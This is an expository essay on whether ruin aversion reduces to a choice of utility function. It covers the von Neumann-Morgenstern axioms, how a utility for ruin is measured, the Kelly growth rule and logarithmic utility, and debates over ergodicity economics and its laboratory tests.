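# Whether Ruin Aversion Reduces to a Choice of Utility Function

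## Expected utility and how a utility function is read off from choices

Ruin aversion is the policy of giving up some expected gain to lower the chance of ruin. Ruin means an outcome after which no further choices or gains are possible, such as a gambler's bankruptcy, a person's death or the extinction of humanity. Households show a mild form when they pay more for insurance than insurers pay out on average. In the debate on existential risk, some philosophers defend a much stronger form, arguing that humanity should put its survival ahead of almost any gain in prosperity.

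In decision theory, the standard rule is that an agent should rank risky options by their average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. People who worry about ruin often reject this rule because a large enough prize can make up for a small chance of losing everything. Defenders reply that the rule averages *utility*, that an agent may give ruin as low a utility as she likes, and that the rule therefore already covers every coherent way of avoiding ruin. If they are right, two people who disagree about a dangerous bet disagree about how bad ruin is, and there is no separate principle about ruin to argue over. Whether they are right depends on what utility is and how we find out an agent's utilities.

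### Lotteries, expected value and utility

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A ticket with an even chance of $100 or nothing is a lottery, and so is an operation with a 98% chance of a cure and a 2% chance of death. The expected value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the quantity at stake, such as money, lives or welfare. The ticket has an expected value of $50. The operation has an expected value only once someone chooses a quantity to measure, such as years of life.

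In letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654, Blaise Pascal proposed that the fair share of a gambler whose game ends early is its expected value in money. This grew into a general rule for choosing between lotteries by their expected monetary value. Buchak's *Decision Theory* lists several problems with the rule, one of which involves ruin. Under the rule, an agent down to her last dollar should be indifferent between keeping it and staking it on an even chance of $2, even if losing it means she cannot eat. Another problem is the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

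In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer independently answered that money brings less satisfaction the more of it one has, and that an agent should average the satisfaction, or utility, instead of the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* includes Bernoulli's example of a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats for everyone, but a rich man does well to buy it for 9,000 and a pauper does not.

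In the modern theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose an agent owns 100 ducats and her utility for any fortune is its square root. Keeping her money gives her a utility of 10. Betting 50 ducats at even money on a fair coin would leave her with 50 ducats (utility 7.07) or 150 (utility 12.25), an expected utility of 9.66, so she declines, although the expected value in ducats is 100 either way. The square root is an example of concave utility, which grows by smaller increments as the quantity grows. Her first 100 ducats add 10 to her utility, and her second 100 add only about 4. This makes her averse to spreads in her fortune.

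A bounded utility function has a ceiling, a floor, or both. Suppose an agent's utility has a floor of 0 at bankruptcy, and every further 100 ducats closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 1. Fortunes of 100, 200 and 300 ducats then have utilities 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If she owns 100 ducats, no prize will induce her to accept an even chance of bankruptcy, because the gamble's expected utility is half of a number below 1, which is less than the 0.5 she already has.

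### The four axioms and the theorem

Bernoulli started from satisfaction and derived choices from it. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern instead started from an agent's preferences between lotteries and asked under what conditions a utility function fits those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four conditions, or axioms.

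Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because few people have a settled ranking between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.

Continuity means that for any three outcomes, a worst, a middle one and a best, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery between the worst and the best. A large enough chance of the best outcome can therefore always outweigh a small enough chance of the worst. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent who would rather go to Rome than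 to Paris would also rather have "Rome on heads, stay home on tails" than "Paris on heads, stay home on tails".

Continuity is the axiom that bears most directly on ruin, and many people doubt it for that reason. They say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, in exchange for $10. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so they do accept a tiny chance of death for a trivial gain. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, agrees that people take such risks but questions whether this supports continuity. People who cross the street may not have the danger in mind, and their taking such risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational.

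Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks the lotteries, by expected utility, exactly as she does. Such a function is called a representation of her preferences. This form of the theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and takes the probabilities as given. The theorem depends heavily on independence, though that axiom is missing from von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list. Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, recounts that later economists found it implicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of a utility function.

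Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, does not change any choice, so the theorem determines a utility function only up to its zero point and scale. In *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, Lynn compares choosing these constants to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Any other change can alter what the agent does, even when it preserves the order of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on expected utility gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being wet has utility 0, being dry but encumbered 5, and being dry and unencumbered 10, then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Ranking the outcomes is therefore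 not enough to settle a risky choice. The distances between their utilities also matter, and preferences between lotteries reveal those distances.

### Three outcomes: ruin, the status quo and something better

The method of measurement is easiest to see with three outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The same method applies when the outcomes are ruin, the status quo and a better state.

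The zero point and the scale are free, so give the status quo utility 0 and the better state utility 1. Next, find out how much risk the agent will run. Offer her a lottery that leads to the better state unless it leads to ruin, and raise the chance of ruin until she stops accepting. Suppose that she accepts at any chance up to 1 in 1,000 and refuses above it. At exactly 1 in 1,000 she is indifferent, so the lottery must have the same expected utility as the status quo:

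0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × u(ruin) = 0

u(ruin) = −0.999 / 0.001 = −999

The same calculation works for any threshold. If the highest chance of ruin an agent will accept is p, the agent's utility for ruin is −(1 − p)/p. A limit of 1 in 100 gives a utility of −99, and one in a million gives −999,999.

The number −999 has no meaning by itself. If the scale ran from 0 for ruin to 1 for the better state, the utility of the status quo would be 0.999. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that the ratios between differences in utility are the same on every permissible scale. On both scales, the step from the status quo down to ruin is 999 times as large as the step up to the better state.

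We can use this one measurement to predict the agent's choices about every other lottery over the same three outcomes. A lottery with a chance p of ruin, a chance q of the better state, and otherwise no change has an expected utility of q − 999p, so she should accept it when the chance of improvement is more than 999 times the chance of ruin. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 2,000 and the chance of improvement is 60%, she should accept, since 0.6 − 0.4995 = 0.1005. With the same chance of ruin and a 40% chance of improvement, the expected utility is −0.0995, and she should refuse.

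The axioms justify averaging in this way, as the lottery she accepted shows. It has a 0.05% chance of ruin, a 60% chance of the better state and a 39.95% chance of the status quo. By continuity, there is a lottery between the better state and ruin that she likes exactly as much as the status quo, and for her it is the one with a 0.999 chance of the better state. By independence, she can replace the status quo with that lottery wherever it occurs as a prize without changing her ranking. The accepted lottery then gives her the better state with probability 0.6 + 0.3995 × 0.999, or 0.9991005, and ruin otherwise. The status quo by itself becomes a 0.999 chance of the better state, and ruin otherwise. She prefers the greater chance of the better prize, so she prefers the accepted lottery to the status quo. Snow proves the general result along these lines, adding as axioms that an agent prefers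 more chance of a better prize and that only the overall probabilities matter in a lottery whose prizes are lotteries.

The measurement works only if the agent is indifferent at some chance of ruin. An agent who refuses the better state at a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, at one in a million, and at every other chance above zero would need a utility for ruin below −999, below −999,999 and below every other negative number, and no real number meets that condition. Stefánsson points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, breaks continuity in this way because it ranks an excellent status quo above any gamble that offers a slight improvement but adds a risk of catastrophe, however small.

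### What "reduces to" can mean

The claim that ruin aversion reduces to a choice of utility function can mean three things. The weakest is that some utility function yields the choice a ruin-averse agent made in a single problem. A much stronger claim is that her choices have a representation, meaning that one utility function yields all her choices between lotteries. The strongest is that her reason for avoiding ruin is that she weighs outcomes by those utilities.

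A single choice is very weak evidence for any particular utility function, because many functions fit it. If an agent turns down a 1 in 100 chance of ruin for the better state, then any utility for ruin below −99 fits, whether −100 or minus a billion. Whole families of functions also fit a refusal to bet money. An agent with 100 ducats who refuses to stake 50 of them on a fair coin could have a square-root utility function, the logarithmic function Bernoulli chose, or a bounded function on which each further 100 ducats halves the remaining distance to the ceiling. These three functions imply different choices when the coin is still fair but the prizes change. In the table below, the agent accepts a bet when its average utility exceeds the utility of keeping 100 ducats.

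| Utility of a fortune | Keep 100 | End with 50 or 150 | End with 50 or 190 | End with 0 or 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 10 | 9.66: refuse | 10.43: accept | 11.18: accept |
| Bounded, with a ceiling of 1 | 0.5 | 0.470: refuse | 0.512: accept | 0.484: refuse |
| Natural logarithm | 4.61 | 4.46: refuse | 4.58: refuse | no finite value: refuse |

All three agents respond to the first bet in the same way. Only the agent with the square-root function accepts the last bet, which carries an even chance of bankruptcy. The agent with the bounded function would accept a smaller chance of bankruptcy for the same prize, but the agent with logarithmic utility would refuse any chance of it, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

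With more choices, there may also be no utility function that fits them all. Suppose that the agent who is indifferent between the status quo and the better state with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin falls ill and has an even chance of dying from the illness. If she survives, she can either go back to the status quo or have the better state with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, and she must decide now. Choosing the status quo leaves her with a 50% chance of ruin, and choosing the better state raises it to 50.05%. Many people would feel that another 1 in 2,000 hardly counts when the danger is already so large, and would choose the better state without hesitation. If she does too, the utility of ruin must be above −999 to fit this strict preference, but it must equal −999 to fit her earlier indifference, so no utility function fits both. She has violated the independence axiom, because the two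 decisions differ only in a chance of ruin that is common to both options. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known pattern of this sort in 1953, using money prizes.

A theorist could still rescue the fit by dividing outcomes more finely, for example by giving "ruin after taking a needless risk in good health" and "ruin when death was likely anyway" different utilities. Buchak illustrates the problem with John Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because he does not want to be a coward. These preferences are circular unless staying at home when the alternative is Rome counts as a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. That distinction is fair to Maurice, but if a theorist may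 distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes, and fill in the missing preferences herself, then no agent ever breaks an axiom and "she maximizes expected utility" rules out no preferences. Most philosophers therefore accept some restriction. Broome would separate two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and James Dreier only if the agent actually does prefer one. A claim that some ruin-avoiding rule has a representation is worth testing only after the list of outcomes is settled.

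Even if a utility function represents an agent's choices over a fixed list of outcomes, the agent may not have the reason one would infer from the function. Imagine a second agent who assigns ruin a utility of only −99 but, out of caution, multiplies every probability of ruin by 999/99, a little over ten. She values a lottery over the three outcomes at q − 99 × (999/99) × p, which is q − 999p. She therefore makes the same choices as the first agent in every problem of this kind, although the first agent thinks ruin is about ten times as bad as she does, and she exaggerates its probability.

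According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on expected utility, several philosophers have argued that being representable by a utility function differs from having one, since the same preferences also fit representations with other beliefs and other rules. Buchak distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximize expected utility. The first takes the agent's utility function as given and requires her to maximize its expectation, while the second requires only that there be some utility function whose expectation she maximizes. The axioms are equivalent only to the second reading. Theorists who regard utility as just a convenient summary of preferences will say that the two agents above have the same utilities and that there is no deeper fact about which of them fears ruin more. Those who take utility to measure something like strength of desire will say that the fitted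 number is wrong about one of them.

### The reduction claim and the reply

The case for the reduction begins with the theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer. That includes people who insure their houses, keep cash in reserve or vote against gambles with the human species. They give up expected money or expected growth but not expected utility, because the low utility of ruin already accounts for their caution. An agent who maximizes expected money has a utility function that is linear in money, and the theory gives others no reason to imitate her. On this view, the ruin-averse critic of expected utility has mistaken it for expected value. The online essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* states a bold version of the conclusion, that anyone with "a consistent direction in which you are trying to steer the future"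 must be an expected-utility maximizer. The defender adds that any remaining ruin aversion is either a large but finite disutility for ruin, which is a value like any other, or a pattern of choices that violates an axiom, and that agents with such patterns may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

Much of this is correct. Concave utility explains a great deal of ordinary prudence, and it is a mistake to complain that expected-utility theory tells people to risk their last dollar. But the theorem covers only agents who obey the axioms, and the argument applies it to all agents. An agent who follows a rule like maxipok violates the axioms, and calling her incoherent for that reason assumes that coherence means obeying them.

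Another online essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, argues that "utility" names two different things. One is a record of how an agent ranks outcomes that she can have for certain. The other is the set of numbers whose average matches her choices between lotteries, and the curvature of those numbers reflects her attitude to gambles. People who hear that rational agents maximize expected utility easily suppose that these agents average how good the outcomes are for them, but the theorem does not establish that. The utility of −999 was inferred from a refusal to take more than a certain risk. Explaining the refusal by the badness of ruin, and then citing −999 as the measure of that badness, is circular unless there is other evidence of how bad she thinks ruin is. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, go further and argue that theorems of this kind can neither establish what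 utilities are nor justify maximizing their expectation. These objections leave intact the claim that a representation exists, but they weaken the inference that people who choose differently about ruin must differ in their values.

Critics and defenders of independence disagree about which choices are reasonable. *On The Independence Axiom* gives the example of a lottery whose common part is a large safety net. It argues that the net lets an agent take more risk on the remaining part, so her preference there may reasonably depend on what else the lottery contains. The defender has a good answer to this example. Only one part of the lottery will come about, so a net that exists only if the coin lands tails cannot help an agent who loses when it lands heads. The critic must then say that an agent may reasonably care about the spread of the whole lottery before the coin lands, including her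 total chance of ruin, even though she will live through only one branch. If she cares about that total in proportion to its size, assigning ruin a utility of −999 or some other number will represent her preferences. If, like the patient, she cares more about a step from no risk to a slight risk than about an equal step from 50%, no utility function on those three outcomes will represent them.

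## Logarithmic utility and rules that maximize long-run growth

A gambler who repeatedly stakes everything on a favorable bet will almost certainly go broke. The growth rule, known to gamblers and investors as the Kelly rule after John L. Kelly, who published it in 1956, avoids this by limiting the stake to the share of wealth that makes wealth grow fastest over many rounds. Its definition doesn't involve utility or ruin, so it is a good first test of the claim that a coherent rule for avoiding ruin always amounts to maximizing expected utility.

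### Deriving the growth rule

Suppose that a bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, and that a gambler can repeat it as often as she likes. If she stakes a share f of her wealth each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Over many rounds the proportion of wins settles near 60%, so her wealth grows in each round by a factor close to

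(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

The growth rule selects the f that makes this factor largest. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the factor, which is the growth rate:

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The slope of this function, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2, so she should stake 20% of her wealth, which will then grow by about 2% a round. If she stakes 40%, the growth rate is slightly negative, and she slowly loses money even though the bet favors her.

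By contrast, an agent who maximizes expected money stakes everything in every round, because staking a fraction f of her wealth multiplies her expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f. If she starts with $100, her expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $8.3 billion. But she has money left only if she wins all 100 rounds, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10^22. Under the growth rule, her expected wealth is about $5,050, and she has $749 if she wins 60 rounds, the expected number.

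A favorable bet can also be ruinous when no single loss is total. Suppose that a fair coin multiplies the stake by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The mean factor is 1.05, an expected gain of 5%. But one head and one tail together multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent who stakes everything shrinks her wealth by about 5% a round in the long run. After 100 rounds the mean of a $100 fortune is about $13,000, yet a player with 50 heads has 52 cents, and only about one player in 100 does as well as the mean. If she stakes a share f instead, a head and a tail together multiply her wealth by

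(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²

This is largest at f = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. At f = 0.5 she breaks even.

### Bernoulli's logarithm

Bernoulli arrived at the same numbers from a theory of satisfaction. He assumed that the satisfaction from a small gain is proportional to its size and inversely proportional to the wealth one already has, so that a ducat means ten times as much to someone with 1,000 ducats as to someone with 10,000. Adding up many small gains on this assumption makes the total satisfaction from wealth x the logarithm of x. Someone who pays 9,000 ducats for his ticket with an even chance of 20,000 will end up either 9,000 ducats poorer or 11,000 richer, and buying it raises her expected satisfaction if she owns more than 49,500. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would value the St. Petersburg lottery at $2, but she would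 put no finite value on a similar lottery whose prizes grew fast enough.

Suppose that an agent with logarithmic utility and wealth w considers the bet that wins 60% of the time. Her expected utility after one round is

0.6 ln(w(1 + f)) + 0.4 ln(w(1 − f)) = ln w + g(f)

Since ln w doesn't depend on her stake, she maximizes g(f) and stakes 20%. Over many rounds, the logarithm of her final wealth is the logarithm of her starting wealth plus one term for each round. She can therefore choose each stake without considering the other rounds, and she stakes the same fraction at every level of wealth. Collins points out in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that she and an agent who cares only about the growth rate do the same calculation whenever a bet multiplies wealth.

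For bets of this kind, the reduction succeeds in the strong sense, since one utility function reproduces all the choices. The exception is a bet that might leave the agent with nothing, because the logarithm gives ruin no finite utility and continuity fails. The two agents still agree in this case, since both refuse such a bet whatever the prize.

### Whether repetition makes the logarithm rational

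*Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) reports that many writers in the 1970s argued from long-run growth that the logarithm was the only rational utility function. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly attacked this argument. In a 1974 paper quoted in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023), he and Robert Merton wrote that the law of large numbers had "tempted" people to replace an arbitrary utility function with the logarithm.

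If one gambler follows the growth rule and another always stakes some other share of her wealth on the same bets, the probability that the first is richer approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. This does not imply that the first has the higher expected utility. The second may be enormously richer in the few sequences where she is ahead, and she may still avoid the worst poverty in the sequences where she is behind. The table below shows what four agents would do with the 60% bet if they started with $100 and cared only about their wealth after 100 rounds.

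| Utility of wealth x | Share staked each round | Wealth after 60 wins in 100 | Mean wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | $0 | $8.3 billion |
| Square root of x | 38.5% | $111 | $165,000 |
| ln x | 20% | $749 | $5,050 |
| −1/x | 10.1% | $455 | $739 |

The shares in the table would be the same for one round or for 1,000. For each of these utility functions, the expected utility of final wealth splits into separate contributions from the rounds, so the best stake in a round does not depend on how many rounds remain. Repetition therefore does not move an agent toward 20%. It can change the choices of agents with other utility functions. Lawson mentions a 1999 paper by Ross showing that an expected-utility maximizer may reasonably refuse a single bet and accept a series of them. But this is far from showing that everyone who expects to bet many times should adopt the logarithm.

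Toda makes a similar comparison for an investor who divides her money between a risky fund and a safe one. Under the growth rule, she puts a share (μ − r)/σ² of her wealth in the risky fund, where μ is its expected return, r is the safe return and σ is the fund's volatility. A standard expected-utility maximizer divides this share by her coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious investors. If the fund returns 8% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe return is 3%, an investor following the growth rule borrows to put 125% of her wealth in the fund. An investor with a coefficient of 2 would invest 62.5%, and one with a coefficient of 5 would invest 25%. Many people who fear ruin would therefore find the growth rule reckless.

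Defenders of the rule sometimes answer that an agent should care about typical results, not averages. In the long run the growth rule gives the highest wealth at the median and at any other fixed percentile. But maximizing the median is a poor general principle for handling danger, because nothing that happens in the worse half of cases affects the median, not even a 49% chance of ruin. Maximizing a low percentile, such as the second, fails when there is a 10% chance of disaster that nothing can prevent. The second percentile is then a disaster whatever the agent does, so this principle gives her no reason to prefer any option. If a strategy were ahead at every percentile at once, anyone who wants more money would choose it, whatever her utility function, but no strategy does this over a finite number of rounds. A gambler who stakes everything comes out ahead if she wins 100 times in a row,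 and anyone who ignores that extremely unlikely case needs a reason to.

Defenders of expected utility can explain the rule's appeal by saying that people find a stake of 20% sensible and a stake of 100% crazy, and so learn that their utility for money is closer to logarithmic than to linear. A bettor could reply that she has never known her utility function and knows only that she wants a policy she can repeat without going broke. She would start from the rule and use the logarithm as a convenient way to calculate with it.

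### Deriving the utility function from the dynamics

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues at the London Mathematical Laboratory have developed the bettor's position into a theory they call ergodicity economics. Physicists call a quantity ergodic when its average over time equals its expected value. Wealth in the 1.5-or-0.6 bet is not ergodic. If a million people each stake everything on one toss, their total wealth rises by about 5%, but if one person stakes everything on a million tosses in a row, her wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) argue that the expected value matters to a group of people who share their winnings, while an individual, who lives through only one sequence, should look at growth over time.

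Peters and Adamou assume that every agent aims to choose the process that, given enough time, will make them richer than the alternative with probability arbitrarily close to 1. When wealth grows exponentially, the average gain in ducats per round does not converge, so agents cannot use it to rank two investments. They therefore look for an increasing function u of wealth whose average change per round does converge. They show that this happens if the changes in u have the same distribution in every round and do not depend on earlier rounds. The average change in u over time then equals its expected value, so an agent who maximizes the expected change in u, treating u mathematically as a utility function, also maximizes long-run growth.

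The way wealth changes determines which function has this property. If each round adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on the agent's wealth, u is wealth itself, and the agent is risk-neutral. If each round multiplies her wealth by some factor, u is the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. If fluctuations grow with the square root of wealth, a case between these two, u is the square root. Peters and Adamou also describe a process whose fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, under which an agent who maximizes growth behaves as if she were risk-seeking. The theory excludes bounded utility because u must keep rising at a steady average rate, and wealth would have to be infinite by the time u reached its bound.

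This account reverses the reduction claim. A defender of expected utility treats the agent's tastes as basic and infers them from her cautious choices. Peters and Adamou give tastes no role and treat the apparent utility function as a by-product of the agent's circumstances. They expect a worker who lives on wages and has no savings to be less averse to risk than an investor whose wealth compounds, and they expect the same person's risk aversion to change when her circumstances do. They also call the standard way of inferring utility from choices circular.

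Their own theory avoids circularity only when the dynamics are known in advance. An agent with a single decision, such as whether to accept a dangerous job, has to imagine it as one of an endless series, and it is often unclear which series is right. She should be risk-neutral if the job's risks add from round to round, but not if they compound. Choosing to measure growth as the ratio of one round's wealth to the last also brings in the logarithm, so a critic may suspect that the theory assumes much of what it is meant to derive.

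### Fixed gains and the axioms

A bet with fixed stakes shows how the time-average rule differs from logarithmic utility. Suppose an agent owns 100 ducats and a fair coin will either add 50 or take away 40. One round leaves her with 150 or 60, as if she had staked everything on the 1.5-or-0.6 coin. If the amounts stay at 50 and 40 in later rounds, her wealth rises by an average of 5 ducats a round, and she accepts under the time-average rule. If the amounts grow and shrink with her wealth, she refuses. An agent with logarithmic utility who faces the bet only once accepts it if she owns at least 200 ducats, however the stakes would have changed in later rounds. No single function of next round's wealth can represent the time-average agent, because she ranks the same lottery differently in the two settings.

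The risk-neutral choice also carries a risk of ruin: an agent who starts with 100 ducats, takes the fixed bet in every round and has to stop when her money is gone has a more than even chance of eventually going broke. The additive model leaves this out because it allows wealth to fall below zero and recover. If ruin is permanent, the agent's wealth does not follow additive dynamics, even if her gains and losses stay the same size.

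*On The Independence Axiom* recommends replacing expected utility with ergodicity economics, which does not require independence. The theory is said to violate independence because the relevant dynamics are those of the agent's whole situation. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a choice between two bets or to some other process, which is the same whatever she chooses. Whether that process is additive or multiplicative may affect which function she should use, and so may reverse her ranking of the two bets. This argument requires a way to assign one function to the whole mixture, and it is doubtful that the theory has one.

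A simpler example suggests the trouble begins with completeness. Suppose a single toss of a fair coin decides whether an agent's wealth will grow at 3% or 1% a year forever, and she could instead have a certain 1.5%. However long she waits, the probability that the gamble has left her richer than the certain option stays near one half. Peters and Adamou's criterion requires a probability near 1, so it does not rank the two options. Taking logarithms does not help, because her growth over time will be 3% or 1% and never the expected 2%. A one-time chance of extinction is also a process with no suitable function, and it is the case that matters most in debates about existential risk, although Peters and Adamou say such processes are "likely to be pathological".

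An agent who maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth avoids these breaches, because she satisfies independence. When she faces many fixed bets that are small compared with her wealth, she behaves almost as if she were risk-neutral, because the logarithm is nearly linear over small changes in wealth. She differs from the time-average agent when a fixed loss would take a large part of her wealth, and her caution there seems sensible. But this is expected-utility theory with a logarithmic utility function, and it gives up the adaptable function that made ergodicity economics distinctive.

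Lawson's axioms for the time-average rule also include one called independence, but his agent ranks whole wealth processes, which are mixed by adding portions of them together, as when an investor holds two assets. The axiom requires that an investor who prefers asset A to asset B also prefer a portfolio of A and C to a portfolio of B and C. An investor who follows the growth rule and rebalances every round can violate this. Let A be cash, let B multiply wealth by 0.6 on heads and 1.5 on tails, and let C do the reverse. Cash is better than B, which shrinks by about 5% a round in the long run. But equal parts of B and C always gain 5% a round, while equal parts of cash and C, which multiply wealth by 1.25 or 0.8, do not grow in the long run.

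Lawson's most distinctive axiom, which he calls ergodicity, requires the agent to rank processes by the long-run average growth of some function of her wealth. Without this axiom, he says, the function could be any increasing one, as in expected-utility theory. He declines to call the function a utility function because it does not describe her attitude to risk. On his view, an agent who uses the logarithm for this reason is not averse to risk and only wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. He admits that the theory depends on what happens as time goes to infinity, and that people live for a finite time.

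### Objections from economists

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives an example in which a growth-seeking agent chooses certain poverty. She has $10,000 and three rounds. Under process A, each round divides her wealth by 1,000, leaving her with less than a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies her wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10^−200,000. Process B gives her a more than 99.9% chance of finishing with $10 million. She chooses A because it has the higher average growth rate, since B's rare disaster lowers the expected logarithm of her wealth by far more than A's steady losses do.

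Peters could answer that his criterion applies to long runs, not to three rounds. If process B continued for 100,000 rounds, the disaster would almost certainly occur. However, the example also counts against an agent with logarithmic utility, who cannot give this answer. She prefers A because her utility is vastly lower at a fortune of 10^−199,994 dollars than at a thousandth of a cent, although nobody could tell the two fortunes apart. A defender of expected utility can replace the logarithm with a function that gives all fortunes below a cent the same utility, and the agent will then choose B. An advocate of the growth rule cannot make a similar change.

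Doctor and colleagues also object that the growth rate of wealth is too simple an aim, because people care about what they consume along the way and want to avoid large temporary drops in income. They add that growth rates are undefined for outcomes that are not quantities. This severely limits how far the rule can be extended, since death is not a low level of wealth, and an agent needs some other way to compare it with living poorly.

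Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that growth-optimal rules are always incompatible with expected-utility theory, and that ergodicity economics is the old growth rule with "a new metaphysical justification". The incompatibility is better understood as a conflict between the principles behind the choices, since an agent with logarithmic utility makes the growth-optimal choice in every compounding bet above. Ford and Kay conclude that any general theory of decision under uncertainty has to include psychology.

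In response, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, say that Ford and Kay wrongly suppose the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They maintain that uncertainty is large where the theory applies. Toda's formulas help explain how people can disagree about this. If an investor holds a fund with a volatility of 20% for 100 years, the standard deviation of her average annual growth rate is only 2 percentage points, and it shrinks toward zero as the period lengthens. Yet the spread in her final wealth keeps growing. After 100 years, a result one standard deviation above the median leaves her with about 7 times the median wealth, and a result one standard deviation below leaves her with about a seventh of it. Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*,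 reply that the eleven authors misread them and that their criticism still stands.

Toda mainly objects that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science. He asks how it would advise someone who lives for three periods, earns an uncertain income and must decide how much to consume and invest in each. Standard theory gives an answer once we specify the person's utility function, but Toda has not seen an answer from ergodicity economics. This is a reasonable complaint about the theory's scope, but the charge of pseudoscience is too strong, because the theory predicts that people's attitudes to risk will change with the dynamics of the bets they face, and experimenters can test that.

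### Laboratory tests

The neurobiologist Oliver Hulme and his colleagues ran the best-known test in Copenhagen. Each participant went through two treatments. In each, the participant started with about 1,000 Danish kroner ($150) and made 312 choices between gambles with two equally likely results. The results were sums to add or subtract in one treatment, and factors that multiplied the participant's money in the other. At the end of each treatment, the experimenters picked 10 rounds at random, carried out the chosen gambles, and paid the participant the final amount. They replaced any sequence that ended below 0 or above 4,000 kroner. Lawson reports that the utility functions the experimenters inferred were close to the logarithm in the multiplicative treatment and close to a straight line in the additive one, as Peters and his colleagues had predicted.

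Doctor and colleagues dispute what this shows. The experimenters applied expected-utility theory to each round separately, as if participants received the money after every choice, but they should have applied it to the final amount, since only that counted. The limit of 4,000 kroner also meant that the changes were not purely additive or multiplicative. People find compound growth hard to estimate, so the multiplicative gambles were less clear to participants. This could have made them more cautious without any change in their utility for money.

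Another difficulty is that participants had wealth outside the experiment. Someone with savings of 100,000 kroner who wanted her total wealth to grow as fast as possible would be almost risk-neutral in both treatments, because 4,000 kroner is a small part of that total. The result therefore suggests that people adapt to the game in front of them, and it is weaker evidence that they maximize the growth of their total wealth. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues also exposed participants to different wealth dynamics and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. Peters and Hulme are among the co-authors, so the study is not an independent check.

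If the effect is real, we cannot safely infer a person's utility function from one kind of bet and use it to predict her choices in another. The effect would not settle how she ought to choose, because people who adopt the growth rule in a game with small stakes could be making a mistake or following a habit that serves them well when the stakes are larger.

### Rare sequences over long horizons

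Paul Samuelson's objection leaves open what drives the choices of agents with other utility functions, if typical sequences do not. Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) answer that over long horizons, rare sequences determine the choices of every agent whose utility is not logarithmic. In the 60% bet, for example, the agent with square-root utility stakes 38.5% of her wealth, and the sequences that contribute most to her expected utility have about 69 wins in 100. For the agent with utility −1/x, those sequences have about 55 wins. The logarithmic agent is the only one for whom they are the typical sequences, with about 60 wins. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of winning 69% of the time or more is about two in a billion, and the chance of winning 55% or less is under one in 1,000.

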